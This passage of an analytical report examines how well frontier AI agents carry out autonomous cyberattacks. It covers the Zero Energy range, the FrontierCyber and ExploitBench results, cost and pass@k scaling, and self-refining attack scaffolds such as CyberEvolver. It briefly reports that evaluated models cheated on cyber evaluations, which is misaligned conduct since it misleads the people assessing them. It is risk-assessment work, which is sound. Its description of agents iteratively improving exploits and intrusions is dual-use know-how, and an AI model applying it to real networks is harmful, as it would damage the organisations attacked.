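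The median costs come to $10 or $11 an hour for both models, so the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. Lin and colleagues give a professional's rate as $60 an hour, so $168 would buy less than three hours of human work. But the comparison leaves out the cost of building and running the range, and nobody has published how long a professional would take to solve it.

The success rates are less certain than they look, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be luck. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* gives July as GPT-5.6 Sol's release date, about four months before GPT-6.2 Astra's.

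### What AISI counts as original research

In The Last Ones, an agent could get a long way by recognising a familiar weakness and applying a known method. Zero Energy offered no such path, and AISI describes the models doing original and experimental security research, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built their own tools and repaired ones that didn't work. The work drew on knowledge of communication protocols, operating system internals and cryptography.

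Human researchers form and test hypotheses to find weaknesses that no write-up describes, so this is stronger evidence of expertise than a high score on puzzles. It also partly answers the doubt that ARTEMIS raised about whether an agent can tell where to look. However, "original" may only mean new to AISI's tests, and some specialists may already have known the methods that the models worked out for themselves.

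The NCSC's review offers an indirect comparison between the models and people. Diario TI, relaying another outlet's summary, reports that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. But they were checking a design, while the models had many hours to experiment on a working network. A fair comparison would give a team of professionals the same starting machine and amount of time.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, the institute had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress still exceeded them.

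### The limits of the Zero Energy result

AISI disabled the models' safeguards against harmful requests, so the results show what the models can do without them. An ordinary customer would get much less help. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and no person or AI responded to alarms. Whether a model can find a route through a network is a separate question from whether it can evade defenders, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

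A misconfigured router on the range also gave the models an unintended head start by letting them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI describes their position as one of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an intruder had already got in. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about initial access. AISI plans to fix the mistake and to test separate starting points inside and outside the network.

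The simulation lacked some protections that a careful company would use. AISI turned off a group of Windows features because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine. This could matter a lot because the goal of the test was to steal a credential. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI.

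Finally, the network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises. AISI notes that this is unusual today, since most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security. The goal was also narrow. An intruder trying to find and copy particular research files would have had more to do.

Some of these simplifications made the test harder. The range had no real users for an attacker to trick into giving up a password, and no forgotten old machines, which often give intruders an easy way in. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. AISI added that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

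The organisations involved have some ties to one another. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) says that the company also helped to build The Last Ones and works with OpenAI on testing and training. These ties aren't evidence of anything improper, but a replication by a team without them would be useful.

### FrontierCyber and real products

A simulated company contains real software, but its builders decide how to configure and connect it. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, took a different approach in its FrontierCyber benchmark, which contains 226 challenges that use current, commercially available software and hardware. Each challenge has no planted vulnerability and sets a goal that testers can verify the model has reached. A challenge may require the model to find a zero-day or to exploit a known vulnerability in a realistic set-up.

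Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work done with OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of the challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and except for the Elite group they don't match the models' results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Challenges that seem hard to a human expert may not be hard for a model, so it is risky to place an AI at a single point on a human scale, such as "as good as a senior tester".

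GPT-6 Astra discovered several zero-days that the older model had missed. One was in a widely used database system, where the model's exploit let it run its own code on the server. Another was in the engine that a common browser uses to run web code. Irregular had switched off the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier that stops web code from reaching the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would need another exploit to get past it. Finding new flaws in software that many experts have already examined is close to what the best researchers do.

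In Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at network attack and vulnerability research. But in tasks about evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One generation of models brought a large improvement in finding and exploiting flaws, but almost none in evading detection. That makes Wittkotter's Type I look closer than his Type II, which depends on staying hidden.

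Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two organisations probably use "hardened" for different levels of defence, since AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network even though its range lacked several protections.

### OpenAI's tests and its "Critical" rating

OpenAI calls for the strictest precautions when a model reaches its *Critical* threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

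OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, *High*, one level below *Critical*. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. At the release, it said that the model met the Critical threshold, in a statement quoted by the blogger Alex Goryachev.

The definition contains no numbers, so "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement. On a strict reading, Irregular's results don't meet the first condition, because the model solved no Elite challenge and beat no fully hardened target. Zero Energy fits the second condition better, and AISI regards its results as support for OpenAI's rating. The rating means that OpenAI thought the risk high enough to act on, but not that the model can break into anything.

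OpenAI reports that its model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on well-protected software. Goryachev gives the previous model's score as 78.5%. According to the security company MindFort, the benchmark has 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, spread over 13 released versions. The agent has to build an exploit that runs code of the agent's choice. MindFort adds that the model found two zero-days during OpenAI's testing and combined them in one attack.

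Despite its perfect score, the model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months and 42.4% on a harder benchmark called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have done worse on the newer vulnerabilities because published discussion of the older ones had reached its training text, or because the newer ones are harder to exploit. In either case, 39% is probably the better guide to how the model would do with a vulnerability that has only just become public.

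### Measuring progress in human hours

Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, researchers can ask how long a task a model can handle instead of how many tasks it solves. They estimate how much time each task would take a skilled person, and then fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the model's *time horizon*. At *t* = *h* the formula gives 50%, so a model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. Researchers sometimes use a stricter success rate, such as 80%, which gives a shorter horizon. In all cases the hours are human hours. GPT-5.5's ten-minute success at reverse engineering would count as a 12-hour task.

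AISI first estimated that the horizon on its narrow cyber tasks doubled about every eight months, and later shortened this to 4.7 months. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months, so over two years a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours at the slower rate and to about 34 hours at the faster one. In a May 2026 post, AISI said that growth had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

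Two years of measurements are a short basis for a forecast, and an exponential curve fitted to past models doesn't show when the trend will change. The human times are also uncertain. A task that takes a person 12 hours may be tedious rather than difficult, and a machine that reads code quickly will gain most on tedious tasks. The narrow tasks also leave out most of what makes a live intrusion hard. The trend supports the view that AI is quickly approaching expert skill in the parts of hacking that AISI can test with short tasks.

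### What a solved test can show

The two Astra models completed the Zero Energy range in its first serious use. This shows that, with their safeguards off and under the test conditions, they can do at least what the range requires. It doesn't show how much more they can do, because the range includes no harder problems. AISI describes its results as a minimum and says the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it has reported.

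Solving a test shows a system's minimum ability only if the success is genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to read the record of a run as well as its score. The router mistake in Zero Energy is a milder example, since an unplanned shortcut can make a solved test weaker evidence of ability than its designers intended.

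Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, cites a warning in Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to stay challenging for years are becoming too easy within months. She also reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

This run of solved tests doesn't show that the models have no limit. A model whose ability would level off just above Zero Energy and one that would keep improving for decades would both have scored 12 out of 12. Tests that models still fail, such as FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, are more useful for telling the two apart. A failure there doesn't establish a permanent ceiling, because it applies to one model with a particular scaffold and budget, and the next model may succeed.

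## What tireless work and more computing buy

A machine that never tires can retry a task, work longer on one attempt, or split the work among copies running in parallel. All three use tokens, which cost money, so testing the second premise means finding out how much more an attacker gets for each additional dollar.

### Repeating an attempt

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is easy to calculate when the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability *p*. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

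pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success and 22 attempts give 90%. An agent that usually fails can therefore be dangerous if failed attempts have little consequence. Twenty-two copies running side by side reach 90% in the time of one attempt, but all 22 use tokens. An agent that makes up to 22 attempts one after another, stopping at the first success, makes about nine on average.

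Researchers have to estimate *p* from a limited number of attempts. Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Large Language Monkeys* by making more than *k* attempts and calculating what share of all possible groups of *k* contained a success. For example, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of its first ten attempts. Of the 252 ways to pick five of those ten, 21 contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. The simple formula with *p* = 0.3 gives 83%. With only ten attempts, neither figure is very reliable.

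### Easy and hard tasks together

In a real collection of tasks, *p* varies a lot. Suppose an agent has a 0.2 chance of success per attempt on 50 tasks and a 0.001 chance on another 50. It stops working on a task as soon as it succeeds.

| Most attempts allowed per task | Tasks solved | Total attempts used | Attempts for each further success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 721 | 16 |
| 100 | 55 | 5,010 | 445 |
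| 1,000 | 82 | 31,865 | 1,000 |

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, which is five for the easy tasks and 1,000 for the hard ones. These averages stay the same throughout, but further successes take more attempts as the agent runs out of easy tasks.

The first tenfold increase in the limit adds only about ten tasks, but the next adds 27. A flat stretch in a curve like this may just be the gap between two groups of tasks, so a tester who stopped after the first increase might wrongly conclude that the agent had reached its ceiling.

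If *p* were zero on the hard half, the agent would never solve more than 50 tasks, however much anyone spent. It's hard to distinguish this case from a very small *p* by experiment, since an agent with *p* = 0.0001 would fail 1,000 times in a row about 90% of the time. Brown and colleagues note that unlimited attempts would solve everything if the model had some chance, however small, of producing every possible text. But budgets are limited, and when the team gave a family of older models called Pythia 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of programming contest problems, none of the models solved any.

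An attacker's *p* can also be exactly zero, for instance when the target has no flaw that would allow the attack.

### The repeated-sampling law

Brown and colleagues measured how the share of solved problems grows on five benchmarks of mathematics and programming. They found that the share *c* often follows the formula

*c* ≈ exp(*a* · *k*ᵇ)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the model and benchmark. The paper says only that the constants are real numbers, but both have to be negative. The logarithm of a share below 100% is negative, which makes *a* negative, and it has to shrink towards zero as *k* grows, which makes *b* negative too.

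Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write the same law as −log *c* ≈ *a* · *k*⁻ᵇ, with both constants positive. Putting their positive constants into the first formula would give a share above 100%.

For the largest Pythia model on a set of mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues give constants that become *a* = −4.113 and *b* = −0.370 in the first formula. The fitted curve then gives these shares:

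| Attempts per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 87% |

Each row costs ten times as much as the one above it. The gain from each tenfold increase peaks at about 30 percentage points and falls to half that by the last row.

The law is a little surprising, because on any single problem the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the slower curve comes from averaging over many problems of different difficulty, including some with a tiny *p*. As *k* grows, the agent solves the easier problems and the average increasingly depends on the hardest ones. In their notation, the law requires the density of problems near a small success chance *p* to be proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). A smaller *b* means that more of the problems have a success chance near zero,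 so progress is slower.

An exception supports this explanation. In an experiment on getting models to break their own rules, one small model did so on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts. There were no very hard prompts to slow the curve, and the share of prompts that succeeded rose faster than the law would predict.

The formula always approaches 100% as *k* grows, so it can't be used to find a lower ceiling. If a model could never solve 5% of the problems, the true share solved would stop at 95% while the formula kept rising. Brown and colleagues also report that the formula fits some of their curves poorly.

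"Large Language Monkeys" included no hacking benchmarks. In its closest test, an open-weight model repaired 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time repaired 43% with a single attempt. The software came with tests that could identify a working repair. On mathematics problems, which had no such check, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain from any method of choosing among the answers was from 40.5% to 41.4% correct.

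### Longer attempts

An agent can build on its earlier progress if it continues an attempt instead of starting a new one. Suppose an attack has ten steps and each try at a step works half the time. On average, an agent that returns to the first step after every failure needs 2,046 tries, while one that repeats just the failed step needs 20. This case is idealised, because the agent must recognise that a step has failed, and the failure must not undo the earlier steps. But it suggests that an attacker with a long task should often use a fixed budget for longer attempts before using it for more of them.

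AISI measured how longer attempts affected progress on its two earlier ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, by running seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 at several token budgets. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

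At 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. If the full 59% gain applied to this model, it would complete about 15.6 steps with 100 million tokens, close to the average of 16 that AISI reported for it in April. It would then have needed about 1 million tokens per step for the first 10 million tokens, and an average of more than 15 million for each later step.

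Logarithmic growth eventually passes any level, so it could count as unlimited in the weakest sense. But each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computing as the last. The evidence for "no levelling off" also covers only the budgets AISI tried, and the steps along the route vary in difficulty, which a straight line doesn't reflect.

The cost can still be small. In another test, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a system meant to keep users' work separate. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The successful search used less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The larger figure better reflects the cost of such a discovery, since nobody knows beforehand which model or run will succeed.

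### Attack and defence on a budget

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured the cost of using AI models for both attack and defence. For attack, they ran each model three times on each of the 39 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. For defence, they used 31 questions about intrusions recorded in a company's logs, which the agent had to search to work out what happened. Most models had a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then rescored the completed records, counting any attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

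| Model | Attack, up to $0.80 | Attack, full run | Defence, up to $0.80 | Defence, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Further successes cost more in the attack figures, as they did in the worked example. With the lower limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved the equivalent of 29.7 tasks for $30.43, or $1.03 each, counting the cost of all three runs. The higher limit added four tasks for another $18.45, or about $4.60 each.

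GPT-5.5 solved 36.7 tasks for $42.47. It solved more tasks than DeepSeek v4 Flash did with its full budget, and its total cost was lower despite a higher price per token. It also used about 21 tool calls per attempt, compared with DeepSeek's 145. DeepSeek could make up for some of its weakness by running longer, but by the end it was no longer the cheaper way to get results. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack tasks, so its *p* was zero for anyone using it this way.

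Extra spending helped defence less. When the team ran DeepSeek v4 Flash again with its spending limit doubled to $4.20, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the range of chance. Kassianik and colleagues think that further spending on an attack lets the agent run more experiments and gives it more chances to recover from a false start. In the log investigations, the extra money often went on more searches after the agent had already missed the important piece of evidence.

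If that pattern holds generally, cheap computing favours attackers, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.5 gained more from the higher limit in defence (6.9 points) than in attack (2.6 points), partly because it had already solved nearly all the attack tasks. The defence questions are also old and public, and GPT-5.5 got 54.9% of the points without access to the logs. The agents had no information about their budgets, and an agent told that it had only $0.80 might have worked differently.

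### Heelan's argument about token throughput

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) described an experiment in which agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Based on the results, he thinks that in the near future a group's ability to develop exploits and break into networks will depend on "their token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ". Token throughput is the number of tokens the group can process in a given period, which depends on its money and hardware.

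Heelan set six scenarios with different goals and protections. The agents had no published exploit to copy, because one of his own agents had only recently discovered the vulnerability. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most of the challenges took less than an hour. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a run cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

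In the hardest scenario, the exploit had to write a file even though Heelan had removed the program's own means of doing so and switched on several modern protections. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, for about $50. He was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150. As he spent more, he kept finding solutions to harder challenges, and he ran out of budget before reaching the limit of the models' ability.

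He limits the argument to tasks that meet two conditions. First, the agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which takes a suitable environment, the right tools and enough ability to use each result sensibly. Otherwise more tokens produce more of the same failures. Second, a fast, accurate verifier must be able to check each solution without a person. Exploit writing meets both conditions, because the program either does something it shouldn't be able to do or doesn't.

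A third property that may matter is whether the agent can find the whole solution on a resettable target and use it afterwards. Breaking into a live network, moving through it, keeping access and copying data out all require some searching in the real environment, and Heelan says his experiment is less informative about these tasks.

A simple model shows why extra tokens might not help there. Suppose each try on a live network succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker expelled with probability *d*, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of ever succeeding is then

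*p* / (*p* + *d*)

With *p* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.10, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%, even with unlimited tries. With *d* = 0, as on a private copy, it is 100%. Tireless repetition won't improve the odds on a live network, but better preparation or more stealth can, and more computing may help with the preparation.

Heelan's conclusion is therefore wider than his evidence, as he partly admits. As a guide to the live tasks, he suggests watching a related job, that of the engineers who keep large online services running. Like intruders, they work on systems where some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the main database. If companies succeed in selling agents that do this work with ordinary models, the same models could probably do more of an intruder's work. In January he knew of no company that had automated the job completely.

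He mentions two weaknesses in the part about exploits. QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the protections, as exploits written by humans usually do, although the way GPT-5.2 combined those gaps in the hardest scenario was new to him. Irregular's later FrontierCyber tests partly address the first weakness, since GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in the engine of a common browser. The Zero Energy runs then showed that spending tokens could also produce results against a whole network, though one without defenders, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

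Heelan asked AI companies to use a very large number of tokens on hard targets and publish the results, even if they found nothing. A published failure would be especially useful for judging the claim of unlimited improvement, because it would show where using more tokens stops helping. Irregular's failures on its Elite challenges are the closest example, but the firm did not say how results on those challenges changed with the budget.

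### When labour was the obstacle

An AI agent's freedom from fatigue matters most against security measures that work mainly by making an attack slow and boring. An attacker can get past them, but only after days of small adjustments that few people want to make. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a security researcher's blog post, argues that such measures are useless against agents, which can keep improving an exploit by themselves. Heelan's experiment supports this, since his agents got past several protections at once through trial and error.

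Other measures rely on a secret with too many possibilities to search. A modern encryption key may have 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to go through them all. Even a million copies would make no practical difference. An attacker has to find a flaw instead, either one that exposes the key or a mistake in how the software uses it.

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* makes the strongest version of the economic argument. It puts the new price of elite attention at ε, the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. The essay argues that models already know the documented types of flaw and a great deal of source code, and that finding vulnerabilities is largely a search problem.

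The cost of a success depends on the success rate as well as the price of attention. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At $30 an attempt, that is $150 when *p* = 0.2 and $30,000 when *p* = 0.001. An attacker who expects to earn $5,000 from a target would go ahead in the first case but not the second.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* predicts that AI will change who gets attacked by making break-ins cheaper. A company with 50 employees may be safe from expert intruders today only because they have more valuable targets. As models need fewer tries or succeed more often, the expected cost of a break-in falls and such companies become worth attacking. Making the hardest steps cheaper would be enough, even if AI couldn't carry out whole attacks. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Irregular gives no cost figures and works in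 the industry that would sell the defenses. But lower costs do make more targets worth attacking, so tireless machines could do a lot of harm even if they never became better than they are now.

### Cheaper tokens and better models

Cheaper tokens and better models both counter these rising costs by letting an attacker solve more tasks for the same money. In the example with 100 tasks, a tenfold fall in price lets an attacker afford 1,000 attempts per task instead of 100, which raises the number solved from 55 to 82. A better model that raised *p* on the hard tasks from 0.001 to 0.01 would also solve 82, with only 100 attempts per task.

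The results match because, when *p* is small, pass@k is close to 1 − exp(−*pk*) and depends only on the product of *p* and *k*. Making ten times as many attempts therefore has about the same effect as raising the chance per attempt tenfold. But when *p* is zero, more attempts don't help, and only a change in the agent, its tools or its information can. On a live network, raising *p* also has an advantage over making more attempts, because it improves the odds of succeeding before the defenders react.

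AISI's results allow a rough comparison of the gains from better models and from cheaper computing. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, or about 5.4 steps a year. If Opus 4.6 instead stayed the best model and the price of tokens halved every year, an attacker with a fixed amount of money to spend would gain about 1.7 steps a year, on the logarithmic trend estimated earlier. The comparison favours better models somewhat, because a token from a newer model may cost more than one from an older model.

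Performance can also improve without a new product. Mythos Preview's better results on The Last Ones in May came from a later version of the same model, and AISI notes that such updates can noticeably change its estimate of what the best models can do.

So the reply is right that today's cost curve is not a fixed limit. But the curve has moved mostly because developers trained better models, and an attacker can't move it just by repeating attempts. To raise *p* by its own work, an agent has to carry something over from one attempt to the next.

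## How an attacking agent refines its own methods

An agent that improves through its own work attempts a task, checks the result, records what failed, changes something and tries again. It may change its instructions for that task, its tools, its general notes or its weights.

The pass@k formula can be extended to cover this. If attempt *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

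1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ... (1 − *pₖ*)

Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance of success. The lesson that the agent draws from each failure can then make a large difference:

| Effect of each failure on the next attempt | Chance on the tenth attempt | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| Adds 5 percentage points | 50% | 97% |
| Halves the chance | 0.01% | 10% |

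An agent that learns the wrong lessons does much worse than one that learns nothing. In the last row, it would still be below 10% after a million attempts. The third premise, that each round makes the next one better, therefore depends on how often the agent's lessons are right.

### Improving an agent for $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with a little computing and no outside help, such as a stronger model, human advice or published solutions. The agent used a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Qwen2.5 family, inside an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks.

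The main tasks came from a competition for high-school students. The team dropped ten unsolvable tasks from a set of 100, put 54 in a development set for practice and kept 36 for the test. It tried five ways of improving the results:

| Method | What changes | What the agent carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Nothing | Nothing |
| Longer attempts | The limit on rounds of interaction | Everything from earlier in the same attempt |
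| Prompt refinement | The instructions for one task | Advice the model writes after reading its latest failure |
| Self-training | The weights | Habits from its own successful practice sessions |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffold | A new way of planning and using tools |

The unmodified agent averaged 0.58 on the test tasks with one attempt at each. The best method raised the score by more than 40%, to at least 0.81. The computing took eight hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and cost less than $36.

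The baseline score comes from one attempt per task and the improved score from several, so part of the gain comes from repetition. But prompt refinement, the most effective of the five methods, also scored higher than the same number of independent attempts, with only one extra call to the model each time to write the new advice. The agent's advice to itself was therefore useful on average, at least on these tasks.

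Most of this gain is available only on targets that can be reset. On a live network, the attacker has to improve beforehand, through self-training or workflow refinement. Both take more computing, because the attacker has to collect practice tasks and test each new version on them. Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gather information about the real target and build an imitation of it to practise on.

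### Why the gains got smaller

Wei and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 1 to 10 and the limit on rounds from 10 to 30, and found diminishing returns from both. In long attempts, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and its growing record of the session could exceed the amount of text the model can process at once.

Workflow refinement produced better scaffolds than the original, even though the same model redesigned the scaffold and ran in it. But the scores went up and down a lot along the way, because the only feedback was the success rate on the development tasks. As a rough calculation, if each of the 54 tasks had an independent 58% chance of success, the average success rate over five runs would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The best of ten workflows that were all as good as the original would then look about 4.6 points better,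 so an agent that keeps whichever version scores best will sometimes keep one that was only lucky.

For self-training, the team ran the agent once on the development tasks and fine-tuned the model on the records of its 33 successful attempts. Five passes through these records improved its results on the test tasks for every number of attempts. After ten passes, the model did better on the development tasks with a single attempt but worse on both sets with many attempts, because its solutions had become too similar.

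An extreme example shows how one score can rise while the other falls. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task solves half of them with one attempt each and nearly all of them with ten. If training makes it solve 60% of the tasks every time and the rest never, it scores 60% with either one attempt or ten, which makes it more reliable but less useful to an attacker who can retry.

Wei and colleagues trained on one batch of records and did not use the improved model to collect a second, so their experiment can't show whether self-training would keep working after the first round.

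### CyberEvolver: a new scaffold for each target

The model in that experiment dates from 2024, and high-school tasks are now easy for the best systems. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on harder tasks with four much larger open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The system keeps the models' weights fixed. It rewrites the agent's scaffold after failed attempts on a target, then attacks the same target again.

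CyberEvolver can edit four parts of the scaffold: the general strategy, the rules for working in the target's environment, the templates that present results to the model, and a library of written skills. After a failed attempt, a language model condenses the record but copies every command exactly, since a small change in a command can alter its effect. The model then lists what the attempt established, ranks the agent's mistakes, and suggests a cause and an alternative for each.

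A target often gives no sign of how close an attack came, so the model also rates the attempt's progress from 0 to 100. This rating is subjective, and CyberEvolver uses it only to rank versions of the agent. The system keeps the two most promising versions of each generation and makes three new ones from each, up to a total of 16 attempts per target. Keeping more than one version reduces the risk that one wrong lesson harms every later version.

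The team compared this with 16 independent attempts by the original agent. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Benchmark | 1 plain attempt | 4 plain attempts | 16 plain attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University competition tasks (192) | 19.3% | 24.9% | 25.7% | 38.1% |
| Penetration-testing scenarios (33) | 32.4% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 65.9% |
| Web vulnerabilities, no description given (40) | 14.9% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
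| Web vulnerabilities, description given (40) | 18.9% | 27.0% | 30.6% | 37.5% |

After the first four attempts, 12 more plain repetitions added only 1.4 percentage points on average. CyberEvolver finished 13.6 points above the 16 plain attempts and used 17.5% fewer tokens. Both gains are in percentage points, unlike the 40% in the earlier experiment.

The last two rows use the same 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications. CyberEvolver solved as many without a description of the flaw as the original agent solved in 16 attempts with a description. Learning from their own failures therefore helped these models about as much as being told what to attack.

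Revision helped the agent solve a university task that only 4.1% of the 1,096 teams in the original competition had solved. The original agent spent all its time on a dead end. A later version solved the task in 18 steps by using the small amount of information that each of the website's responses revealed.

The original agent was deliberately simple, which left a lot of room for improvement. But CyberEvolver also beat the best expert-designed agent for each benchmark, by 14 points on average. The expert-designed agents had only four attempts per target, but the plain results flattened, which suggests that 12 more attempts would not have closed the gap.

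CyberEvolver's results were still rising at its limit of 16 attempts, so the experiment found no ceiling. Fan and colleagues note that with a larger budget the agent might drift or become too specialised. A better model may also achieve more than any rewrite of the scaffold. They list a 90% success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on an earlier version of the web benchmark, where the model was given no description of the flaw. That version had grading errors and the test used only 34 of the 40 tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 30.6%, but the difference is very large.

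The main limitation for the third premise is that CyberEvolver restarts from the original agent on each new target, so it doesn't use what it learned on earlier ones. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether its improvements carry over to new targets, because existing benchmarks don't group similar vulnerabilities finely enough.

The CyberEvolver team tested a rival method called ACE, which keeps one written playbook for all targets. With four attempts per target, ACE did worse than four plain attempts by CyberEvolver's original agent in nine of 16 comparisons. When the team gave ACE a separate playbook for each target and 16 attempts, its score with Kimi K2.5 on the university tasks rose from 34.4% to 43.2%, still below CyberEvolver's 54.7%. The extra attempts may explain some of that rise, but advice that helps against one target can easily be useless or harmful against another.

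### SelfOp: a guide for later tasks

A shared guide can work if the agent is careful about what goes into it. *SELFOP* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to do this. SelfOp changes only a written guide and its reference documents. The model's weights and the rest of the scaffold, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, stay fixed.

The tasks come from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real programs. The agent receives a program's code and a description of its vulnerability, so it doesn't have to find the flaw unaided. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which is an early step towards an exploit. An automated check then tests whether the input triggers the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one.

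SelfOp works through the training tasks in batches of 16. For each task, the model identifies which check the attempt passed or failed and what the agent did to cause that result. It judges the agent's behaviour before seeing the guide, so that the guide doesn't bias the judgement, and then looks for the instruction, or the missing instruction, behind any mistake. In one case, the agent had submitted a near copy of an existing test for the repaired program. The model traced this to the guide, which didn't explain how such a test differs from an input that triggers the flaw.

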